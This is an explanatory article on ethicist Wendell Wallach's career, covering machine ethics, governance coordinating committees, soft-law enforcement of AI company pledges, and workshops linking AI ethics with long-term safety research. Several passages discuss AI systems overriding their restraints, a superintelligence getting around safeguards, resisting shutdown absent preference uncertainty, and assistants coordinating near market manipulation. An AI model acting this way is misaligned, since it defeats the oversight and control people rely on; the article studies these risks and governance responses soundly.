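# Wendell Wallach: from machine ethics to the governance of near- and long-term AI risks

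## What did Wallach work on first, and why did he turn to governance?

Wendell Wallach (born 1946) is an American ethicist of technology. He worked for many years at Yale University's Interdisciplinary Center for Bioethics and later at the Carnegie Council for Ethics in International Affairs, a nonprofit in New York, and is now emeritus at both. He is best known for two books. *Moral Machines* (2009), which he wrote with the philosopher Colin Allen, is about machine ethics, the study of how to make computers and robots take ethical considerations into account when they choose actions. *A Dangerous Master* (2015) covers emerging technologies in general, from gene editing to artificial intelligence, and how societies might keep control of them. Between the two books, his main interest moved from the design of machines to their oversight. He and the lawyer Gary Marchant proposed coordinating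 committees for new technologies, and from 2018 to 2021 he led an attempt to convene an international congress on the governance of AI.

Wallach came to ethics from business. In the 1980s and 1990s he ran two computer consulting companies, with clients such as PepsiCo International and the State of Connecticut. He turned them over to partners and employees in 2001 because he had books he wanted to write, he explained in the Future of Life Institute's podcast interview *Machine Ethics and AI Governance with Wendell Wallach* (2019). He was then invited to the first meeting of a Yale working group on technology and ethics, started by Bonnie Kaplan and Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who later wrote *Superintelligence*. Bostrom left after about a year, Kaplan had an accident a year later, and Wallach took over as chair.

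### Building ethics into machines

Wallach met Allen and Iva Smit at a conference in Baden-Baden, and the three began to ask how to put moral decision-making into a computer. In *Why Machine Ethics?*, Allen, Wallach and Smit (2006) gave an engineering reason for doing so. Hundreds of people contribute to a modern machine, and different companies supply its parts, so nobody may fully understand how the whole will react to new inputs. If the designers cannot predict what a system will do, they cannot make it safe simply by checking its behaviour in advance. They gave a minor example from Allen's drive from Texas to California. His credit card company's computer blocked his card at a petrol station because it found no purchases along the way, and a person on the telephone had to lift the block. They then asked how people would feel if an automated medical system refused a relative a life-saving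 operation.

*Moral Machines* contains a chart the three had worked out together. One axis measures a tool's autonomy and the other its sensitivity to ethical considerations. A hammer has neither, while a thermostat has very little of both, since it registers the temperature and switches the heating on or off. Wallach and Allen drew boundaries between three levels of machine morality farther out on the chart.

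The lowest is operational morality, in which the designers can foresee nearly every situation the system will meet and program its responses in advance. The values in the machine are therefore those of the designers or their employer. The software that blocked Allen's card is an example.

A system needs functional morality when its programmers can't foresee every situation it will face. It must then weigh its options using its own procedures, which the authors, borrowing from *Star Trek*, called "ethical subroutines". Wallach's example in the Carnegie Council's *Creative Reflections on the History & Role of AI Ethics* (2021) is the self-driving car, because no engineer can list everything that may happen on a road. In an earlier lecture, he described a care robot that brings medicine to a housebound patient who refuses to take it. This case is near the boundary between operational and functional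 morality. The robot is still only operationally moral if its programmers expected refusals and fixed one response to them, but it needs functional morality if it has to weigh the patient's wishes against their health.

Normal adult humans have full moral agency, the highest level, which is usually taken to involve consciousness, understanding and free will. Wallach and Allen did not expect machines to have these soon. They thought designers did not need to settle whether machines ever would, because for practical purposes it was enough for a machine to behave as a moral agent would.

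A top-down design for a moral machine starts from an explicit theory or set of rules, such as the Ten Commandments or the utilitarian principle of the greatest good for the greatest number, which engineers translate into algorithms. The advantage is that everyone can see the rules. On their blog, Wallach and Allen (2008) granted that rules can successfully restrict robots in very limited settings. Outside those settings, the rules conflict or require knowledge the machine doesn't have. For example, a robot ordered to protect people from harm must recognize that a surgeon holding a knife over a patient is not an attacker. A single principle works no better. Wallach pointed out in *The Challenge of Moral Machines* (2009) that a utilitarian computer would need extensive knowledge of the world and of human psychology, and enormous computing power, to work out which action did the most good.

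In bottom-up designs, the system starts without explicit rules and learns by trying actions and receiving rewards for good ones, somewhat as a child does. Some versions imitate evolution instead. Such a system might pick up moral distinctions that nobody has managed to write down, and on their blog Wallach and Allen rated the approach "promising" and rules and principles only "moderate". In 2009, however, learning algorithms could not match even very young children.

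Better algorithms created a different problem. In a Carnegie Council podcast with Wallach, Allen discussed Delphi, a language model that researchers at the Allen Institute for AI had trained to make moral judgments about situations that users typed in. Delphi condemned mashing potatoes "violently" to feed one's children, and it approved of genocide if that saved a certain number of people. Allen, who was defending his own book, blamed the researchers' decision to reject top-down methods and rely on training alone. Delphi's mistakes are good evidence that training can leave strange gaps, but it was a small, early system compared with later language models, so they are poor evidence that training always will.

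Wallach and Allen recommended a hybrid of the two approaches, with virtue ethics as the model. A virtue such as honesty sets a standard, and the agent learns from experience what honesty requires in each case. The agent can then use the standard to correct mistakes in its learning, while experience can give it judgment that a rule alone lacks. But a hybrid has the engineering problems of both, and Wallach thought it would also need what he called supra-rational faculties, including emotions, a sense of social cues and an appreciation that other people have minds of their own. Engineers could build crude versions of a few of these, but nobody knew how to combine them. When the Future of Life Institute interviewer asked him in 2019 for working examples of machine ethics, Wallach said there wasn't much.

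### Friendly AI, and a forecast

Other people were then working on a neighbouring problem called friendly AI, a term that came from Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose Singularity Institute later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. They started with superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human abilities, and asked how anyone could keep such a system friendly to humanity. The machine ethicists worked first on trains, care robots and bank software, and expected machines to grow more capable by stages. In 2006 Allen, Wallach and Smit flatly denied that advanced robots would enslave or exterminate people. But Wallach spoke at the Singularity Summit in 2007, and in *The Challenge of Moral Machines* in 2009 he allowed that future robots might want to override their restraints. He took this as a reason to build morality into a system's foundations rather than add it afterwards. The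 two approaches did not properly meet until the mid-2010s, when AI researchers began working on how to match AI to human values, which they called value alignment.

Wallach and Allen did expect a more immediate danger. Anthony Beavers, in his 2009 review of *Moral Machines*, cites a forecast from page 4 of the book that within the next few years there would be "a catastrophic incident brought about by a computer system" that made a decision without human oversight. A month before publication, Wallach and Allen had told their blog's readers that such a disaster was "just a matter of time". They mentioned a semi-autonomous South African army cannon that had killed nine soldiers and wounded fourteen in October 2007. That accident happened too early to confirm the forecast, and Bioethics Today's *The state of our robotic overlords* mentioned doubts that the robotic part of the gun had anything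 to do with it.

Wallach and Allen had identified a real type of failure, but they were too confident about the date, and their forecast, taken literally, did not come true on time. The nearest candidate in those years was the "flash crash" of May 2010, when automated trading deepened a plunge in US share prices, but prices largely recovered within the hour. The two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019 are much closer to what they described. Flight-control software acting on faulty sensor readings repeatedly pushed the aircraft's noses down, and 346 people died. But a decade had passed by then, and pilots were in the cockpit struggling against the software, so "without human oversight" does not fit well. Allen has also spoken of drivers who died because they misunderstood what "self-driving" meant, a real harm from automation but hardly a catastrophe in the book's sense. When Wallach listed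 technological disasters in 2015, from thalidomide and Bhopal to the Gulf oil spill, he named none that a computer had caused alone.

### From machines to their oversight

After *Moral Machines*, Wallach noticed that very few people understood the social effects of new technologies outside their own field. Experts in biotechnology knew little about AI, and hardly anybody knew about geoengineering, the use of technology to counteract climate change. He decided to write a primer on what could go wrong, and he says its last chapter led him to governance. The shortage of working moral machines may also have contributed, though he does not say so.

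While he was writing, he and Marchant kept returning to two difficulties. The first is the pacing problem, the gap that opens when a technology develops faster than the law and ethics meant to oversee it. The second is the Collingridge dilemma, which David Collingridge described in 1980. A technology is easiest to steer early on, when nobody yet knows what its effects will be. By the time the effects are plain, the economy and people's habits depend on it, and changing course is very hard. Wallach's favourite illustration is social media, which had become part of everyday life before anyone realised how people could use it to undermine democracy. The two difficulties make each other worse, because slow lawmaking means the rules arrive late, when Collingridge expected them to do the least good.

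Wallach accepts the dilemma only in part. In his launch talk for *A Dangerous Master*, Wallach (2015) rejected the dilemma's "simplistic binary logic" and argued that every technology passes through inflection points, where a small push can lead to a very different outcome. One of his examples was the US Supreme Court's 2013 ruling that human genes were not patentable, when, by the estimate he cited, 44 percent were already patented. This is a good counterexample, because it shows an intervention working after a practice had taken hold. His other example was health authorities' preparation for pandemic flu, which he credited with making a repeat of 1918 significantly less likely. This example is weaker, because a virus is not a technology with investors and users behind it, and less than five years later COVID-19 showed how much preparation was still missing.

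*A Dangerous Master* covers genomics, synthetic biology, nanotechnology, geoengineering, AI and augmented reality, among other technologies. Wallach opened the launch talk by predicting that the social disruptions, health and economic crises, environmental damage and personal tragedies made possible by new technologies would "increase dramatically" over the next 20 years. This is a safer prediction than the one from 2009, because he did not define how large an increase would count as "dramatic" and the period runs until 2035. He said he hoped people would act and prove him wrong.

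Much of his case for the prediction rests on complex adaptive systems, such as financial markets or living bodies. These systems have many interacting parts, can reorganise themselves abruptly under pressure, and behave in ways that none of their parts does alone. Wallach listed five reasons why these systems fail. People may be incompetent or dishonest, as in the BP oil spill, or the design may be flawed, as at Chernobyl. People may also underestimate unlikely events, or meet a "black swan" that no one foresaw. The fifth is what the sociologist Charles Perrow called a normal accident, in which something goes wrong although nobody has done anything wrong. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, three components failed at the same time. The engineers had planned for each failure but not the combination, and there were far too many possible combinations to check them all.

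This bears directly on machine ethics, although Wallach does not spell out the connection. Ethical subroutines address a machine's bad choices, but they do little about accidents that arise from interactions between machines, or between machines and the institutions that run them. Dealing with those accidents requires someone to watch the whole system.

His 2015 proposals therefore went well beyond programming. He wanted governments to fund research into a technology's social effects alongside the technology itself. He said such research had received 0.3 percent of the US nanotechnology programme's budget. He wanted engineers to treat responsibility as a design requirement and decide who would answer for a system's failures before building it. He doubted that ordinary arms control could work for autonomous weapons, because the difference between a legal weapon and an illegal one might be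 a few lines of code that the owner could add after the inspectors had left. He proposed instead that states declare it evil in itself for machines to make decisions that kill people.

For everything else he relied on a mixture of hard and soft law. Hard law consists of statutes, regulations and treaties that governments can enforce. Soft law consists of standards, codes of conduct, certification, laboratory procedures, insurance terms and similar measures, which set expectations that governments do not directly enforce. Anyone can propose soft law, and its users can drop it when the technology changes, so it is a natural answer to the pacing problem. Wallach admits that rival groups can issue competing rules and that there is seldom a penalty for breaking them. However, a company that ignores its insurer's conditions may lose its cover. He would still use hard law where the stakes require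 enforcement. He and Marchant devised the governance coordinating committee to decide, for one technology at a time, which tool suited which gap.

In his preface to the 2024 edition of *A Dangerous Master*, Wallach (2024) kept his argument but corrected it in places. Clean energy costs had fallen much faster than he predicted, and he had not fully covered the rise of digital wealth and the "inordinate power of tech titans". The omission matters more for his proposals than the error about clean energy, because soft law depends heavily on the goodwill of the companies it addresses. He wrote that after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, the leading AI companies were steering legislators towards rules that suited them, including rules too expensive for smaller competitors to follow. He called this corporate capture and saw a large, informed public as one counterweight. The preface also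 includes existential risk from superintelligence among the "speculative nightmares" that progress in machine learning had reawakened.

When the Future of Life Institute interviewer suggested in 2019 that Wallach had gone from bioethics to machine ethics and then to AI governance, he replied that all three had been in his work from the beginning, "but the emphasis has changed". His early writing partly supports this. Allen and colleagues had already said in 2006 that if moral machines ran up against clear limits, people should rely less on autonomous systems and intervene more in their decisions. And in the 2015 talk, Wallach still recommended machines with moral decision-making faculties. But four of the six strategies for safe robots that he and Allen listed in 2008 were ways of programming or training the robot. In 2015, programming morality was one suggestion in a long list, and he spent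 far more time on who should provide oversight.

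## What is a governance coordinating committee, and how would it work?

A governance coordinating committee (GCC) would keep track of one emerging technology, look for gaps in its oversight and bring together the people who could fill them. It would have no power to make law. Marchant and Wallach outlined the idea at a conference in Phoenix, in *Governing the Governance of Emerging Technologies* (2013). Two years later they published the full proposal as *Coordinating Technology Governance* in Issues in Science and Technology, under the slightly different name "Governance Coordination Committee".

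### Many overseers, no coordinator

Besides the pacing problem, Marchant and Wallach worried about too many bodies acting at once. Their example was American nanotechnology policy in the 2000s. Several federal agencies worked on it, and the National Nanotechnology Initiative coordinated much of their work. The Wilson Center, a think tank, ran a separate project that produced reports and held meetings. Universities in Arizona and California had nanotechnology research centres. The chemical company DuPont wrote a risk framework with the Environmental Defense Fund, and three standards organisations opened discussions of safety. Marchant and Wallach counted more than a dozen significant soft-law programmes for this one technology.

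They criticize the lack of coordination, rather than the work itself, for keeping the work from reaching the "critical mass" that might have made a difference. They name no accident or injury that followed, so the nanotechnology case is better evidence of duplication than of harm. Their evidence of harm comes from biotechnology, where the legal scholar Gregory Mandel found that overlapping statutes and agencies had confused companies and slowed development.

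Others had already called for coordinators. Ryan Calo, a law professor, for example, wanted a federal robotics commission. Marchant and Wallach thought government oversight of AI was necessary but not enough, because companies, insurers, professional societies and courts also shape the technology. They wanted a body that could deal with all of them.

### What the committee would do

Wallach and Marchant compare a GCC to an orchestra conductor, who plays no instrument but keeps the players together. *An Agile Ethical/Legal Model for the International and National Governance of AI* (Wallach and Marchant, 2018) lists the committee's jobs. It would first collect in one place every significant programme and proposal for governing the technology. Its staff would monitor these for gaps, overlaps and contradictions. In an example from 2015, a committee on drones might notice that the Federal Aviation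 Administration was not going to deal with privacy, and work out with industry and advocacy groups who should do so and who should pay.

The committee would also give early warning of new problems that no programme covered, and score existing programmes on whether they met their own goals. It would then convene the interested parties, try to negotiate a solution with them, and publish recommendations. Journalists could ask it which dangers were close and which were speculative. Marchant and Wallach thought this could have helped with genetically modified crops, where reasonable concerns about herbicide resistance got mixed up with frivolous alarms on social media.

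The committee might recommend speeding up a technology as well as slowing it down. If companies' overlapping patents were blocking research, it could bring the patent owners together. If a product was likely to cause serious social problems, it could press for answers before the product went on sale.

The order of remedies developed gradually. The 2013 proposal was for a committee "mandated to avoid regulation where possible". Under the 2015 proposal, the committee would try soft law first and turn to legislation only if nothing else was possible or sufficient. A longer version of the 2018 paper added two steps before soft law. It appeared in *Control and Responsible Innovation in the Development of AI and Robotics*, a report Wallach edited for the Hastings Center, a bioethics institute.

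The committee would look first for technical and ethical solutions. Engineers might add safety features or build moral decision-making into the machine, which was the programme of *Moral Machines* and is now one tool among several. Sometimes a society has to settle on a norm. For example, there is no right answer to what a self-driving car should do when every option kills someone, but the public can still tell manufacturers what it will accept. The committee would also check that a technical fix was feasible and affordable, because in the authors' experience some engineers propose "fanciful gadgetry".

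For self-governance, Wallach and Marchant wanted each AI company to have a technology review board, which would consider worst cases, the fairness of the data and who would answer for a failure. Ordinary research ethics boards can miss these issues. For instance, if a company develops a care robot without testing it on elderly people, no human-subjects review takes place. Because managers can easily ignore a review board's reports, an AI ethics officer would have the right to take the review board's concerns to the company's directors.

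Soft law comes next, and hard law comes last. Wallach still wanted some statutes to protect rights, deter dangerous practices and deal with flagrant violations of standards. The order is also tactical. The committee could warn an industry that legislation would be more bureaucratic than any rules the industry designed for itself, and legislators might listen more readily to a committee that had tried everything else. Wallach calls this mixture agile governance because the earlier remedies are quicker to revise than statutes.

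### The precedents

The closest precedent was the International Council on Nanotechnology (ICON). It ran forums for companies, scientists and campaigners, a database of studies on the risks of nanomaterials, and a wiki of good practice called the GoodNanoGuide. Industry members each paid $50,000 a year and provided most of its funding. Some nongovernmental organisations distrusted this arrangement and were reluctant to take part. A GCC would pay more attention to the rules themselves than ICON did, which concentrated on science and risk management.

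A governance coordinating committee would deal openly with the interested parties, perhaps hundreds of organisations, and would not expect them to agree. The National Research Council's expert committees, by contrast, each consist of 12 to 20 specialists with no direct stake in the question, who meet for a year or two, partly in private, and write a consensus report.

Marchant and Wallach also cite the Pew Initiative on Food and Biotechnology (2001–2007) and the Wilson Center's nanotechnology project (2005–2011), which became the main meeting places in their fields without anyone planning it. Each lasted about six years, and ICON was inactive by 2015. They say a GCC must be more stable, but most of the funding they suggest would come from the same kinds of sources that supported these earlier groups.

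### A global committee, and enforcement without a regulator

Wallach and Gary Marchant designed the GCC for the United States in 2015. By 2018 they also wanted a global committee that would work alongside national or regional ones. Countries can write their own rules for self-driving cars, but only an international agreement can settle whether to restrict autonomous weapons. A global committee could also publish best practices for countries that lack the means to write their own standards, and a regional committee could adapt them to local needs. The global committee might be part of the United Nations or independent of it. No country had set up a GCC when Wallach edited the Hastings report.

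The 2018 paper's more important addition was a set of ways to enforce soft law indirectly. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer-protection agency, can act against deceptive business practices, and it has treated a company's failure to keep a public promise as deception. A GCC could therefore write a code of practice for AI companies to sign, and the FTC could pursue signatories that did not comply. Companies could avoid this by not signing, or by making promises too vague for anyone to prove a breach.

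Courts provide a second route. In a negligence case, a company can cite its compliance with a well-known standard as a partial defence, and the other side can use a failure to comply against it. But a case can usually be brought only after somebody has been harmed. Government and corporate buyers can act earlier by refusing to buy from suppliers that fail to meet a standard, as many already do with the ISO 9000 standards for quality management.

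After huge losses on asbestos, some insurers required companies handling nanomaterials to adopt risk-management programmes. A GCC could help insurers choose similar standards for AI. Journals could refuse papers, and funders grants, from researchers who had not followed a code. These refusals would affect universities more than a large AI company, which can pay for its own research and publish it on its own website.

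### One case through the whole procedure

Wallach and Marchant suggested opaque machine learning as a suitable first subject for an international meeting. A neural network can reach a decision that no one can explain, and investigators may be unable to find out what went wrong after an accident. Wallach and Marchant wanted guidelines on when a system may be exempt from transparency requirements, what tests a risky system must pass before release, and where nobody should use an opaque system. They did not take a case through every step, but their procedure is detailed enough to try on one, such as an online lender that uses a neural network to approve or refuse loans. They mention a real loan system that made racially biased decisions even though its records did not state the applicants' race.

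The committee would first collect the existing rules. In 2018 these included American credit law, which requires lenders to give reasons for refusing credit, and the EU's data protection regulation, which Wallach and Marchant read as granting a right to an explanation. The engineers' association IEEE was drafting separate standards on transparency and on algorithmic bias. The Partnership on AI, an alliance of companies and nonprofits, had declared that people should be able to understand AI systems. The two laws overlap in requiring reasons, but they leave a gap because neither specifies how a lender can get reasons out of a network that its own engineers cannot interpret.

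If researchers then found biased refusals at one lender, the committee would warn other lenders that used the same software. It would check whether lenders that had adopted existing codes did better, and call a meeting of lenders, software companies, regulators and borrowers' groups.

Engineers would try to solve the problem first. They might build a tool that showed which facts had led to a refusal, or feed the network pairs of imaginary applicants who differed in only one respect. If this was not enough, the lender's review board would have to decide who is responsible for a wrongful refusal and consider what would happen if every lender bought the same system. The board would keep monitoring the system after launch, because a system that keeps learning may change its behaviour, and few companies can afford to retest it constantly.

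The next remedy would be a standard. It might exempt a network that only sorts the lender's mail, require bias tests and a certificate for one that advises on loans, and bar an opaque network from deciding mortgage applications alone. Insurers could ask for the certificate, and a government loan scheme could exclude lenders without one. The FTC could act against a lender that falsely advertised its compliance. The committee would recommend a new statute only if all this failed. It would review the guidelines after a few years.

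The example also shows a drawback of leaving law until last. Borrowers not protected by existing law would continue to be refused unfairly while the committee worked through the earlier remedies. Wallach and Marchant allow that rights may need legislation, but they don't say how to decide when a case should go straight to it.

### Money, appointments and rivals

The authors listed the practical difficulties in their 2013 slides, including funding, authority, membership and accountability, and ended with "Too complicated? Hopelessly naive?" In 2015 they replied that governments and private institutions can carry out complicated solutions once they recognise the need, which often takes a tragedy. In 2018 they asked most of the same questions again and left the answers to negotiation among the parties.

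The Issues in Science and Technology article suggests that a legislature could fund a pilot, a foundation could pay for the committee, or government and industry could share the cost, as the Environmental Protection Agency and car manufacturers do at the Health Effects Institute. Marchant and Wallach advised against relying on industry fees alone, as ICON had mostly done, unless neutral experts separated the companies from spending decisions.

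Their proposal was less detailed on how a leader would be appointed, and it did not say who could dismiss a bad one. They admitted that whoever funded the committee would probably influence the choice. They hoped that respected people, such as retired leaders from industry, government, the military or universities, would take up the cause, and that a steering committee drawn from all sides would keep it honest. They also recognised that a committee needs both credibility and influence, and that each depends on the other.

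Wallach and Marchant expected rival bodies to stay away if they thought a GCC would take their ideas and authority. The committee would therefore have to offer things they could not easily get alone, such as news of who else was doing the same work and access to people who could adopt their proposals. This is a reasonable exchange for a small research centre, but a large standards organisation has less to gain. The committee would also be publicly scoring the organisations it needed, which would make their cooperation harder to get. Anyone can also start a coordinating body. By 2018 the United Nations and the World Economic Forum were both convening high-level groups on digital technology or AI, and Wallach and Marchant had warned in 2015 that having several coordinators for one technology defeats the purpose.

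Rubio-Licht (2026), in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*, reported that leaders from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing a standards body to test advanced models before release. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had suggested modelling such a body on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority. American brokers must join that authority and pay its fees, and a federal agency supervises it. Unlike a GCC, a body that AI companies had to join on the same terms would have compulsory members and a steady income.

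### Do companies keep voluntary promises?

Critics say soft law gives companies something to show the public while they avoid binding rules. Marchant concedes much of this. In his essay for the Hastings report that Wallach edited, he wrote that the "good guys" comply and the "bad guys" do not, that companies can use soft law for "whitewashing", and that vague wording makes compliance hard to measure. He argues that nothing better will be available soon because AI develops too quickly and affects too many industries for comprehensive regulation. In *Why Soft Law is the Best Way to Approach the Pacing Problem*, he suggested that soft law may be the worst form of governance except for all the others, adapting Churchill's remark about democracy.

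In the Hastings essay, Wallach was too confident that there would be no comprehensive regulation of AI for some time unless a disaster forced it. He thought this "safe to say", but the EU adopted its AI Act in 2024 without such a disaster. He has since put more weight on hard law. In the 2023 paper *Given the Absence of Hard Law, the Roles for Soft Law Functions*, Wallach, Reuel and Kaspersen wrote that an international treaty "would be preferable", but that soft law should start in the meantime because the problems were urgent.

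Marchant's own data support his critics. In a 2021 survey, described in Brookings' *How soft law is used in AI governance*, he and Carlos Ignacio Gutierrez found 634 AI soft-law programmes from 2001 to 2019. Only about 30 percent publicly mentioned any way of enforcing or implementing them, and this figure is generous because it counts staff training and an internal "champion" as mechanisms. According to *Soft law 2.0*, an article on the same database, 79 percent of the programmes were principles, recommendations or strategies, and only 2.5 percent were certification or voluntary programmes. The article proposes including incentives and enforcement from the beginning. One of its examples is the video game industry, which created age ratings to avoid government regulation. This example supports both sides, since the industry did regulate itself but also avoided a law.

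Later evidence comes from *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025), which scored 16 companies on the commitments they had made to the Biden administration from 2023 onward. The average score was 53 percent, with OpenAI highest at 83 percent and Apple lowest at 13 percent. The researchers counted only what companies had disclosed by December 2024, so a company with a low score may have kept commitments without disclosing it. Apple had signed just five months before that date. Every company reported its models' capabilities, which also helps promote them, but none met the commitment to help citizens understand AI.

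One of their findings is mildly encouraging for a GCC. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association that publishes guidance on such commitments, averaged 74 percent, against 41 percent for the other ten companies. But these six also include the richest and most closely watched AI developers, so coordination may explain little of the difference. Wang and colleagues also criticised the White House for creating no mechanism to monitor the commitments, and a GCC could have monitored them.

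At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, twenty companies promised to publish safety frameworks setting out which risks they would not accept and what they would do about them. Eight had not done so by late 2025, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025). In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) examined the twelve published frameworks and found them too vague for an outsider to tell whether a company had kept its word. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) points out that the companies themselves define safety, judge whether they have achieved it and interpret the results.

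Companies can also rewrite their promises. Zhu (2026) compared successive versions of these frameworks in *Silent Revision* and found that 75 percent of the traced changes weakened or removed a commitment. In their own accounts, the companies did not clearly identify 64 percent of the material changes, or 30 percent on a more lenient test. An AI model did the first round of coding and no second person coded independently, so the exact figures deserve some caution. Even so, the pattern is bad for the FTC route, because the agency has little to enforce once a company has dropped a promise.

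Marchant's better reply is that soft law can "harden" into regulation. His example in the Hastings essay was a California resolution that only expressed support for a set of AI principles. Zhu explains that California has since passed a law requiring large developers to publish their frameworks and justify material changes within 30 days, and that the EU's code of practice requires signatories to send each update to its AI Office. These frameworks began as voluntary promises. But neither jurisdiction requires a list of changes, so a company can justify a revision without identifying every promise it has weakened.

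The American federal government has done less. In September 2026 six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a White House commitment on independent audits and internal controls. President Trump called it "morally binding", but Duball reported in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that nobody had announced a way to enforce it. When Trump named the agencies that would deal with bad actors, he left out the FTC. The agency keeps its powers, but the omission gives little sign that the White House wants to use them. Because Trump also opposed federal legislation and Congress was deadlocked, a GCC would have had trouble using the threat of a federal law to pressure companies.

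### The opposite objection

The American policy analyst Adam Thierer argued in *Permissionless Innovation* (2014) that people should be free to try new technologies by default, and that anyone who wants to stop them must show that serious harm is likely. He thought society could deal with most other problems as they arise. On this view, a committee whose job is to find gaps will always find some, and it may delay useful products because of harms that never happen.

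Marchant and Wallach can answer that a GCC could not veto a product, would look for the lightest remedy first, and might remove obstacles to research. They also thought companies would want its help, because the public can reject a technology, as much of Europe did with genetically modified food. In 2015 they wrote, "Gone are the days when a company could plow ahead unilaterally." But the release of ChatGPT seven years later suggests that a company could still act unilaterally.

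The two camps are closer than this suggests. Thierer contributed a paper on American AI governance to a special issue on soft law, IEEE Transactions on Technology and Society's *Access Volume 2, Issue 4, 2021* (2021). Its editors, Gutierrez, Marchant and Michael (2021), chose the papers from an Arizona State University project. The Charles Koch Foundation, a well-known supporter of free-market causes, funded that project. The funding shows that soft law appeals to people who want less regulation, though it does not discredit the research.

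Thierer's objection becomes stronger if indirect enforcement works. Once insurers, funders and government buyers all demand the same standard, a small company may have to meet it to operate, even though no legislature has voted for it. Marchant and Wallach acknowledged in 2015 that soft law lacks the procedural protections of ordinary regulation. Their open forum and steering committee would give such a company a chance to speak, but Marchant and Wallach describe no right of appeal.

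## How did he try to bring near-term ethics and long-term safety researchers together?

In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on dangers from powerful technologies, invited leading AI researchers to a meeting in Puerto Rico. The main subject was the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most mental tasks. Wallach attended, as did James Moor, a philosopher of computing at Dartmouth. Wallach later told the Future of Life Institute that they were the only two people there who had been active in machine ethics, and that they were "backbenchers". He had not heard of value alignment before the meeting, and he realised that most of the people proposing it had little idea that machine ethics existed.

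The AI researchers' interest in safety was new. In 2009, Bart Selman, a computer scientist at Cornell, had co-chaired a panel of AI researchers that was sceptical about machines escaping human control. In Puerto Rico he said that most AI researchers now had some concern about superintelligence, because of recent breakthroughs in computer perception and learning. But the organisers had invited few of the engineers who study why complex systems fail, or how pilots and autopilots interfere with each other. Wallach concluded that the organisers either did not know this work or did not consider it a high priority.

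During the meeting, Elon Musk promised the institute $10 million for research on AI safety. Wallach talked to Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, about bringing all these people together, and the two of them applied with Selman for some of the money. Marchant joined as a fourth co-chair to cover governance, and the Hastings Center ran the project.

### Three workshops

Each workshop lasted two days and had 20 to 25 participants. About 50 people took part in all, and they had very different opinions of superintelligence. Participants included Nate Soares, who ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and Andrew Critch, who worked on existential risk at Berkeley. Yann LeCun, the head of AI research at Facebook, was a well-known sceptic about such risks. Shannon Vallor, a philosopher of technology, and Colin Allen came from the ethics side. Other participants included a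 specialist in resilience engineering, a Navy programme officer, diplomats and the psychologist Daniel Kahneman.

According to the introduction to the project report, which Wallach edited, the workshops began in autumn 2015, but Russell writes in the same report that the first was in April 2016. Russell's date is more likely, because John Havens had just published his book *Heartificial Intelligence* when he attended the first workshop, and the book came out in February 2016. David Roscoe of the Hastings Center also wrote of "the past two years" of workshops, and the last one was in spring 2018. The earlier date may be when the grant began.

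At the first workshop, participants explained their own approaches, and at the second they compared value alignment with machine ethics in detail. The third used a future version of smartphone digital assistants as a case study. The participants agreed to leave out unemployment and autonomous weapons because other groups were already addressing them.

### Should anyone work on AGI yet?

Some participants had come mainly to prevent harm from AGI or superintelligence. Others thought AGI was unlikely, or not worth much attention for another 10 or 20 years, and a few feared that talking about it would turn the public against a useful field.

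Russell did not think superhuman AI was close, since it still needed several conceptual breakthroughs. But companies and governments were investing enormous sums, and nobody had a technical argument that superhuman AI was impossible. He pointed out that the physicist Ernest Rutherford had dismissed the idea of extracting energy from atoms as "moonshine" in September 1933, and that Leo Szilard had thought of the nuclear chain reaction the next day. Many machine ethicists replied that existing systems were already doing harm. They did not want limited money and politicians' limited attention to go to a speculative danger.

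Russell then asked whether people would want to start work on controlling superintelligence now if there were even a ten percent chance of it arriving within fifty years. Everyone at that workshop, including committed sceptics, agreed that the possibility was worth taking seriously. This was progress, but it settled little. A machine ethicist could say yes and still want nine-tenths of the money to go to present harms. The question also assumed that work done now would help with superintelligence, and the participants disagreed about that.

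### Does near-term work help?

Some people who worried about superintelligence doubted that ordinary safety work would protect against it. They thought a superintelligent system could get around any safeguard that kept it from its goals, so the only real protection would be to give it the right goals. On this view, teaching a care robot to respect a patient's wishes is worthwhile but does nothing to reduce the danger from superintelligence.

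The best reply was that nobody knew how a superintelligence would be built, and that advanced systems would probably develop from whatever methods solved the problems of the day. The report's example was deep learning, the method behind large neural networks. If these networks stayed opaque, people might reject them for critical uses, and advanced AI might develop from other methods.

This reply has turned out about half right. The most capable systems of 2026 descend from the deep learning of the 2010s, so the people studying its faults were studying the right technology. But developers built these systems without waiting for anyone to make deep learning transparent.

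Russell thought long-term research could in turn help with everyday products. A digital assistant that pays bills and answers email has to learn what its owner wants from what the owner does, perhaps with help from data on similar people, and weigh the harm a mistake could do against the nuisance of asking. It also has to leave other people's money alone and not pester them on its owner's behalf. Workshop participants extended the case to assistants that first arrange meetings with one another and later coordinate share purchases in ways that come close to market manipulation. The case was a good choice because people could work on it without having any opinion about superintelligence.

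### Was value alignment rigorous enough?

Russell objected that in standard AI, engineers give a machine a fixed objective, which it then pursues regardless of anything they forgot to mention. His group proposed an alternative called cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, in which a person acts roughly in line with their preferences. The machine is designed only to satisfy those preferences, but it isn't given them and has to infer them, mainly from what the person does.

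The machine is safe because it is uncertain about what its owner wants. Suppose an assistant is considering selling some of its owner's shares. It estimates a 60 percent chance that the sale would be worth $100 to the owner and a 40 percent chance that it would cost the owner $100. Selling at once has an expected value of $20 (0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 100), and doing nothing is worth zero. If the assistant asks first, and the owner knows which case it is and stops a bad sale, the expected value rises to $60 (0.6 × 100). A machine designed only to satisfy its owner's preferences therefore has a reason to ask, and for the same reason to let the owner switch it off. That reason disappears if the machine becomes certain of what the owner wants, as Russell acknowledged in Carnegie Council's *Control and Responsible Innovation of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), a public panel on the project's findings.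 It also weakens if the owner often makes mistakes.

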